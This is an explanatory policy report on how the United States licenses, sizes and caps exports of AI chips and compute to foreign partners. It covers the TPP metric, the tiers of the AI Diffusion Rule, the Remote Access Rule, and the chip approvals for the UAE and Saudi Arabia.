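# Sizing and monitoring large AI compute exports to foreign partners

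## What is exported, and who licenses it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. American companies design most of the strongest chips, so a country that wants a large AI data centre usually has to buy American designs. The seller may need permission from the US government, depending on where the country is and who will use the chips. The government mostly refuses permission for sales to hostile countries. Friendly countries are harder, because officials have to decide how much compute each should get, which companies there may hold it and on what terms, and how to check afterwards what happened to it.

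Large exports of AI compute usually consist of assembled servers rather than loose chips. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and stack the servers in racks. High-speed networking connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one training run. One common rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.6 million, according to the National Law Review (2026), a US legal-news publication. TPP, the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, combines operations per second with the bit length of the numbers processed. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, has a TPP of about 15,800, so one such rack equals roughly 164 H100s. US rules cover both the bare chips and the computers that contain them.

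### Four roles

Exporting AI compute involves four roles. The chip supplier sells the chips or servers and ships them abroad. The data-centre owner provides the land, the building and the power connection. The cloud operator runs the machines and rents out time on them, and the final customer uses that time to train or run models. Google, which designs its own AI chips, can fill all four roles at one site, but the roles can also be split among companies in several countries. For example, an American firm might sell servers for a site in Malaysia where a local property company owns the building, a Singaporean cloud company owns and runs the servers, and a laboratory in another country rents them remotely.

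Four is a simplification. In January 2025 the US government split its scheme for pre-approved data centres in two. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) attributes this partly to the fact that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the hardware, secure the computer systems or use the compute. A contractor that controls the log-ins can matter as much as the building's owner.

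The separation has legal consequences because export controls developed around goods that cross borders, and the final customer of a data centre receives no goods. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. US officials had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them in a nearby country. The National Law Review connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of advanced AI chips, but adds that some of the hardware was probably smuggled on to China.

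Since November 2026, more than one of the four parties has had duties. The supplier must find out whom the data centre serves. The owner or operator may need its own permission if it later starts selling large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries, even if the chips arrived lawfully (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### Licences, BIS and country groups

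An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient, usually with conditions. In the United States, two agencies issue most of them. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls licenses weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" goods, including AI chips. The International Trade Administration defines dual-use goods as items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications.

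Most dual-use exports need no licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) overview, whether an export needs one depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, its end use and its end user. An office laptop for a bank in Paris raises no concern on any of these four factors. A rack of advanced GPUs for the same bank raises a concern on technical characteristics, but may still be exported without a licence because France is a close ally. If the rack is going to the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company instead, the seller needs a licence. BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance, summarised in Mondaq (2026), that the requirement depends on where the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the recipient is located.

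When a seller does apply, BIS reviews the application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for exporters to ship without applying if they meet the stated terms. Some of the most generous recent treatment of partners comes through these exceptions, so counting licences would leave out much of what the United States allows.

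The export rules sort destinations into country groups, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Group A consists of partners, with separate columns for members of arms-control regimes and for countries that qualify for wider licence exceptions. Group B is a long list of countries eligible for some exceptions. Group D has columns for five concerns: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Group E covers state supporters of terrorism and countries under unilateral embargo. The D:5 column follows the State Department's list of embargoes and includes China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country, and "restricted country" here means Macau or any D:5 country.

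A country can appear in several groups. Under the approach BIS took in 2023, advanced chips need a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless the country also appears in A:5 or A:6, the columns for favoured partners. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was then in D:3 and D:4, so advanced chips for its AI data centres needed a licence because of D:4, which concerns missiles.

BIS has since stopped relying on the groups alone. In July 2026 it moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). That would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only government agencies and a list of approved companies. Four months later it imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion (the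 movement of an exported item to an unauthorised user, place or purpose). None of the five is in Group D. Whether a shipment needs a licence now depends on the country table, the chip rules and, for the UAE, a list of companies.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

American firms design most of the advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and other countries assemble the servers. The United States claims authority over these chips even when they travel from a Taiwanese plant to a Gulf data centre without entering American territory.

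The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out which items are "subject to" the US export regulations. These include everything physically in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. The threshold is normally 25 per cent of the goods' value, or 10 per cent if they are bound for countries in Group E. For some sensitive items, any controlled US content is enough.

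The remaining category, certain foreign-made "direct products" of US technology or software, matters most for chips. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* defines a direct product as the immediate result of using a technology or software, including processes and services as well as goods. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, an item with no American parts can still qualify if it follows a US design or was produced using US design software or US-designed equipment. Advanced chip plants depend on such software and equipment, so few leading chips fall outside this category.

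BIS can require a licence for any item that is subject to the regulations, but an item does not need one just because it is subject to them. This distinction became important in November 2026, when BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips but, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, kept the direct-product rule for them worldwide. A Taiwanese-made chip going to an ordinary French customer therefore remains under US jurisdiction but needs no licence. If the exporter knows that the customer's data centre will serve a large Chinese client, BIS already has the authority to require a licence.

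Other governments license related goods, though their measures are narrower. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods but issue their own licences. By October 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) gives this as an apparent reason for the tighter American rules of that month. Taiwan is not on the list but licenses strategic goods under its own trade law. China, also not on the list, restricted exports of rare earths and permanent magnets in October 2025, then suspended the measure after trade talks with the United States, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year* (2025). None of these measures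 sets how much AI compute a foreign country may hold; that depends on the American decision.

### The rules since 2022

US policy has changed direction several times in four years.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, among them Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists them.
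- January 2025: the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement and caps on compute for most countries.
- May 2025: under the Trump administration, BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and will replace it.
- November 2025: the Commerce Department approves chip sales to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.
- July 2026: BIS gives the UAE government and named companies licence-free access to advanced chips.
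- November 2026: BIS issues the Remote Access Rule, which requires licences for chips going to data centres that serve large customers from restricted countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Remote Access Rule, formally titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still amend it. The rule calls AI chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies. Agencies do not have to reword older regulations, so both terms are now in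 use.

### What each side wants

The United States has at least four aims in deciding on these exports. It wants sales for its chip and cloud companies and the influence that comes when other countries build on American technology. It also wants to deny computing power to rivals, above all China, and to keep the most advanced AI development at home.

An executive order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a later order that year was titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had imposed the 2022 controls to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The AI Diffusion Rule most clearly reflects the wish to keep compute at home. Companies with its broadest authorisation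 had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq.

The goals of selling chips and denying access to them conflict most openly. During the 2023 rulemaking, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. In January 2026 the bureau moved partway towards the sellers' position with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. To protect domestic supply, the rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.

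A partner government usually wants economic growth, some control over its own AI industry, and security. The goal of growth conflicts with US efforts to deny China computing power when the partner's data centres depend on revenue from Chinese customers. If the National Law Review is right about what drove chip imports in Southeast Asia, the Remote Access Rule threatens part of the business that companies there built data centres to serve. The rule also favours American firms in the partner's own country. In Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries, recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the new licence requirement if the exporter files reports, but local competitors are not.

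Autonomy is the most sensitive issue for foreign partners, and the UAE rule shows why even a favoured one might object. The approved list in the Federal Register names eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, whose approval has no expiry date. It also names two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By that date they must become US companies or apply again. This puts pressure on them to become American, although the UAE government had hoped to build a national AI champion. Emirati government agencies can get the chips without a licence, which gives them some real independence, but the exemption does not cover state-owned corporations.

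The United States and its partners have more in common on security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the UAE's new status by citing the country's military cooperation against Iran and its export controls, and partners have their own reasons to protect expensive data centres from theft and sabotage. But partners also want a supply of compute that no foreign government can cut off, and US licensing cannot offer that. BIS lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower place in the country groups among the consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of the Remote Access Rule.

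## Measuring compute and capping it by formula

Officials who want to limit how much compute a partner receives need a unit that works for chips of different makes and ages. Counting chips doesn't work, because one chip sold in 2025 can do the arithmetic of several sold in 2022. The US uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide whether a chip falls under its export controls, and in January 2025 the Biden administration used the same unit to set caps for most of the world's countries.

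### How TPP works

The definition is in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list, the entry for advanced chips. BIS rewrote much of that entry in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural network computation consists mostly of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. Many chips support several bit lengths, in which case the notes require the one that gives the highest TPP.

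For the version of the H100 that goes into large servers, Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The notes exclude the shortcut, which halves the figure to about 989 trillion. The datasheet has already counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so only the bit length remains:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

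At 8 bits the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The number of H100 equivalents in any other quantity of compute is its TPP divided by 15,800.

According to *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the limit.

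### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures only arithmetic, and its most obvious omission is memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the H100 and the newer H200 contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. Their TPP is therefore the same, and a cap in TPP would count them equally. But the H200 is better at inference, which means running a finished model, because it has six stacks of more advanced memory where the H100 has five.

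The gap is clearer with chips under the control threshold. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that these chips, including Nvidia's H20, did not count towards the country caps. The H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's TPP but moves data to and from memory somewhat faster. That speed can matter more than raw arithmetic for running large language models, so a country could have built up a good deal of inference capacity without using any of its cap. BIS has since started to count memory bandwidth in at least one policy. Its January 2026 revision of the licensing policy for China and Macau offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog.

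TPP also doesn't measure how chips are networked. Fifty thousand H100s in one tightly linked cluster have the same total TPP as 50,000 scattered among a hundred companies, though only the cluster can readily train one very large model. BIS's first version of the controls, in 2022, did count the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, essentially an H100 with slower links, and BIS dropped the test a year later. The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, trained its models on H800s, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

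Actual performance also falls short of the theoretical peak that TPP measures. Meta reported using between 38 and 43 per cent of that peak when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,384 H100s. An operator with less experience, or with software less mature than Nvidia's, would get less out of the same hardware. Because TPP measures speed rather than total work, a cap on installed TPP does not limit how long the owner can keep a training run going.

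TPP is still useful because anyone can calculate it from a datasheet before a chip ships, which is not true of utilisation or software quality. But measures like this become outdated. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the US government dropped an earlier formula that year because it no longer distinguished between cheap machines built from ordinary microprocessors and the specialised supercomputers that worried officials.

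### The tiers and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule went further than any other US rule has in sizing AI chip exports by formula. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in these countries could buy chips for sites there without a licence or a cap, once they had certified how they would use the chips. The bottom tier consisted of the restricted countries, for which BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. The caps applied to the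 middle tier, which included every other country.

CSIS notes that the middle tier was mixed, with India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. It also included the NATO members Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the tier as countries that Washington believed had not yet adopted controls on advanced chips like those in the top tier. The caps depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it built, so a Polish company could not escape them by building in Germany.

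A buyer in the middle tier had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit.

| Route | Limit | H100 equivalents | Counted towards the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, if the government had an agreement with the United States | up to 1.58 billion TPP | about 100,000 | Yes |
| Company with national approval, per country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
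| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million TPP | about 1,700 | No |
| Company with universal approval | 7 per cent of the company's own compute in any one middle-tier country | varies | No |

The country cap applied to the running total of TPP for all chips BIS licensed to a country from the start of 2025, so chips that had arrived earlier did not count. BIS would presume approval until the total reached 790 million, and then refuse. Exporters had to attach a purchase order to each application, and BIS would generally license no more than the order covered, which made it harder for one buyer to reserve a country's whole quota in advance.

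Small orders had their own exception. The exception's limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company and covered purchases from all sellers, so a firm could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under this exception, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

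The two kinds of approved company match the two parts of the scheme for pre-approved data centres, national and universal approval. Any company from outside the restricted countries could apply for national approval, one country at a time. Universal approval was only for companies from the top tier. It had no fixed TPP limit, but a company could place at most 25 per cent of its compute outside the top tier, and at most 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Both kinds of approval required companies to meet strict security standards.

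An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have put up to 500,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 140,000 in any one of them, such as Brazil, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance.

The country cap mainly limited buyers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not vetted. It was never a ceiling on the total compute inside a country, though the table does not show this. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page of guidance for exporters, confirms that a company's allocation stopped counting against its host country's cap once BIS had approved the company. A country with a government agreement and two nationally approved companies could have reached about 11.7 billion TPP by 2027, or roughly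 740,000 H100 equivalents, not counting small orders or American cloud data centres.

### Where the numbers came from

Gibson Dunn reports BIS's explanation that the company allocations represent clusters about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Each step in the rule's table equals a round number of H100s at exactly 15,825 TPP each: 40,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025, 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

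In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, called Colossus. A nationally approved company could have reached the same number in the last quarter of 2025, a little over a year later, which closely matches the 12-month lag BIS intended. CSIS estimates that Colossus had only a third of that compute in 2024, and if CSIS is right, the lag was shorter than BIS intended. Either way, the lag depended on a forecast, because BIS fixed the schedule through 2027 all at once, when nobody could be confident how large the largest cluster would be two years later.

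The country cap is harder to explain. It equals exactly 50,000 times 15,800, so it too began as a round number of H100s. The White House said the cap was meant to keep US technology available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and other local businesses, but did not explain how it chose the number. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance adds that the three-year plan was meant to give industry predictability while limiting the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced models.

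The January 2025 cap of 50,000 H100s was generous if the aim was to keep middle-tier countries from training frontier models. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the same rule began to control a model's weights, in about two months. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. Meta had trained its largest Llama model on a third as many H100s as the cap allowed.

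So a government that concentrated its whole quota in one cluster could, in theory, have matched the frontier training runs of early 2025. CSIS expected governments to steer quotas towards national projects, since access was first come, first served. Few middle-tier countries had the engineers for such a run, and the largest clusters elsewhere would have kept growing. Still, the country cap was too high to rule out frontier training in its first year. It would have been a stronger barrier in 2027, when 50,000 H100s would have been small compared with the largest clusters.

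Compute is only loosely linked to capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) warns that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model, and that training compute does not track every risk. It treats compute thresholds as a filter for deciding which systems to examine more closely. A cap that leads straight to refusal relies more heavily on compute being an accurate measure.

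CSIS offers another reading, that the country cap was mainly meant to reduce the surplus of chips in circulation that might reach China. This is more plausible and does not depend on where the frontier is. But it gives no reason to choose 50,000 over 20,000 or 200,000. Choosing a number would require estimating how much compute leaks from each country, and a cap based on such estimates would hardly be the same for India, with 1.4 billion people, as for Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000.

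### A worked example: 35,000 GB300s

In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. How would that amount have compared with the caps?

Using figures from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, CSIS converts the largest company allocation of 5.064 billion TPP into 84,400 GB300s, which implies 60,000 TPP per GB300. That agrees with Nvidia's published peak of about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, since 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At that rate, 35,000 GB300s total 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100 equivalents.

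People in the industry often use "GB300" to mean a single GPU, but Nvidia also uses it for a module with one CPU and two GPUs. If each of the 35,000 units is a module, the total doubles to 4.2 billion TPP.

Bit length adds further uncertainty. The H100 has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits, but the newer GPU's TPP is only about 40,000 at 8 bits and much higher at 4 bits. The regulation uses the highest value. Developers have so far done most large training runs at 8 or 16 bits, so the lower figure better reflects the newer GPU's performance in training.

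| What one GB300 means | Total TPP | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the 790 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, at 8 bits | 1.4 billion | about 89,000 | 1.8 |
| One GPU, at 4 bits (the regulatory method) | 2.1 billion | about 133,000 | 2.7 |
| A module of two GPUs, at 4 bits | 4.2 billion | about 266,000 | 5.3 |

All three totals exceed the basic country cap. A government agreement would have raised the cap to 1.58 billion TPP, enough for the 8-bit total but not for the other two. A nationally approved company could have held 2.1 billion TPP from the second quarter of 2026, but 4.2 billion only from the fourth quarter.

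The rule leaves little room for this confusion because applicants add up the TPP of each integrated circuit, so a module with two GPUs counts twice. An approval for a number of "GB300s" is ambiguous, and the two readings differ by the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s.

### Do fixed caps shrink?

Critics complained that the caps would lose value as chips improved. CSIS calculated that the 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 B200s, or 13,200 GB300s. Assuming performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, it estimated that they would equal about 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027.

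The objection is a little misleading. The cap was a fixed amount of computing capacity, and 13,200 GB300s provide as much as 50,000 H100s, so a partner would have had the same capacity with fewer machines to house and power. But the partner would have fallen behind everybody else, and BIS's own schedule shows how fast. In early 2025 the country cap was larger than a single approved company's allocation, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth the size of one.

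Defenders can fairly answer that this was intended. The rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries behind the frontier, and it gave ambitious buyers a growing allocation if they accepted security requirements and inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also committed to annual reviews of the country allocations for later years, and explained in its guidance that it had set no figures beyond 2027 because security needs and the AI industry were changing. CSIS proposed annual revisions and a new intermediate tier for countries with large investments at stake. Either change would have met most of the objection, though annual revisions would have reduced the predictability that BIS wanted to give the industry.

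### Would partners turn to China?

A more serious objection was that capped countries would look elsewhere for compute. *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), published in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, judged the rule very unlikely to work and warned that it might have the opposite of its intended effect.

In the short run, foreign partners had few alternatives to US chips. According to CSIS, Nvidia's best chips in early 2025 had between 5.6 and 8 times the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, two had used Ascend chips. CSIS cited a projection of 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million higher-performance accelerators in the United States alone. It also expected China to supply its own companies first.

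CSIS was more worried about the longer run, when it thought India, the Gulf states and others might build a middling but independent supply of chips, either for narrow commercial tasks or on open designs such as RISC-V, which no single country controls. It expected American control to last only while compliance cost less than switching, the alternatives stayed inefficient, and China's chips improved more slowly than Washington assumed. Only the first of these conditions was even partly in American hands, since BIS wrote the compliance requirements.

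The rule's control on model weights did not apply to published weights. CSIS argued that this would push middle-tier developers towards open models, a field in which Chinese companies were already prominent. But CSIS also noted that a developer planning a very large open model would probably need to rent compute to train it, and the cloud company might refuse because it could not verify beforehand that the developer would publish the result. A country that adopts a Chinese open model also still needs chips to run it, and in 2025 the best available were American. Losing a country to Chinese models is therefore different from losing it to Chinese chips, and the caps bore more directly on chips.

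### Who would have lost sales?

Malaysia stood to lose the most. CSIS cites a projection that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Fifty thousand H100s with their servers and cooling draw perhaps 70 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the 2027 figure. Most of the AI hardware for the rest would have had to come through approved companies. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken the company over the 7 per cent limit for a single country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there, so the rule was meant to stop some of the business that Malaysia would have lost.

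India and Brazil also had large projects at risk, including a proposed 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil. Some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia, however, would have found it easier to buy chips, because they already needed a licence for every advanced chip and could have placed small orders without one.

Defenders of the caps had two replies. The first, which CSIS calls a common rejoinder, was that the caps affected few buyers because over three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the top tier. CSIS rejects this argument because it ignores what countries like Malaysia were planning to build and amounts to telling them that they may not try. The second was that demand would move rather than disappear. Australia, with about 3 gigawatts planned, could take data centres that would otherwise have gone to Southeast Asia, and a Malaysian owner with empty racks could lease them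 to an American cloud company. Nvidia would then sell many of the same chips to different customers.

How much of the demand would have moved this way is uncertain and depends on whether partners accept an American cloud as a substitute for their own chips. A rented American server will often be enough for a bank that only wants computing services, but not for a government that wants a supply nobody can switch off. The CNAS (2025) report on global compute, from the Center for a New American Security, says that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. Someone who shares that view might support the caps because they steered buyers towards American operators, or oppose them because they slowed deployment overall.

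### The rule was never enforced

Evidence from practice cannot settle these arguments, because BIS never enforced the caps. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS had put up a public dashboard to track each country's progress towards its allocation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule or the requirements due to start on 15 May. No country had to stop buying because it had reached 790 million TPP, and no company moved chips to stay under 7 per cent. Some firms may have changed their plans in the months before May, but that would show how they reacted to an announcement rather than how the caps worked.

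Both camps therefore rely on predictions. If a middle-tier country buys Huawei chips today, the caps did not cause the purchase, and continued smuggling does not show that the caps would have failed to reduce it.

The caps remained in the text of the regulations for more than a year after the policy ended. As late as August 2026, the regulations still included instructions for applicants on calculating TPP for countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation", according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them. BIS formally removed the caps in November 2026 but kept TPP as a unit, and current rules still set thresholds in TPP, including one of 12 million.

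Order size has also remained a trigger for tougher terms. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reported that in 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring countries that wanted more than 200,000 advanced chips to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department denied that this would bring back the AI Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the old rule, unlike the proposal, never required buyers to invest in the United States. Under the proposal, countries placing large orders would have negotiated terms instead of facing a fixed limit.

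## Setting the amount by agreement between governments

The United States had already negotiated chip exports with two Gulf governments. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the UAE and the United States agreed a framework for cooperation on AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports, citing unnamed sources, said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country.

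If all of those chips were GB300s, counted as single GPUs, G42's 100,000 a year would come to 6 billion TPP, or about 380,000 H100 equivalents. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company accumulate 320,000 H100 equivalents in one country by 2027, so G42 could have imported more in one year than the rule allowed over three years. The reported framework also counted chips instead of computing power, so the computing power it allowed would have grown with each new generation of chips without renegotiation.

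### From announcement to delivery

The chips were slow to arrive because rules that predated the AI Diffusion Rule still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 the press reported the first licences under the framework, all for American companies.

The Commerce Department gave local companies their first approvals on 19 November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which most readers take to mean 35,000 each. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

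Power figures help show whether a "GB300" here means one GPU or a module of two. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of US policy, estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts each. In October 2026 Humain announced a plan for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, or up to about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. The two figures are close, and a module would need about twice the power, so Just Security was probably counting single GPUs. The licences are not public, so the legal unit is still uncertain.

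The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that the "first batch" of chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). He gave no number. Just Security reports that G42 had received nothing beyond this batch when the rules changed in July.

| Buyer | Plan | Authorised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
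| G42 | 100,000 a year (press reports, May 2025) | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in November 2025; no numerical limit from July 2026 | A first batch by May 2026, size unknown |
| American companies in the UAE | Up to 400,000 a year (press reports, May 2025) | Licences reported in October 2025; no numerical limit for eight named companies from July 2026 | No complete public total |
| Humain | 600,000 over three years (its own announcement) | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in November 2025 | Some chips in December 2025, number unknown |

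The three columns hold different kinds of numbers. The plans are goals, two of them known only through unnamed sources, while the authorisations are legal limits. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can say how much of the planned or authorised hardware is working.

Humain's case suggests that factors other than licences can limit a buyer's purchases. Its October 2026 plan covers fewer chips than the Commerce Department approved eleven months earlier, with large deployments starting only in mid-2027. Humain may have other orders, but Just Security also reports signs of weaker demand in the region for the most advanced chips. Even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models.

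### What decided the amounts

The Commerce Department did not explain the figure of 35,000 in its statement. G42 and Humain received the same number even though G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain's plan averaged 200,000. If officials had started from each company's stated needs, the numbers would probably have differed. It seems likelier that they wanted to treat two neighbouring partners equally, though no official has confirmed this.

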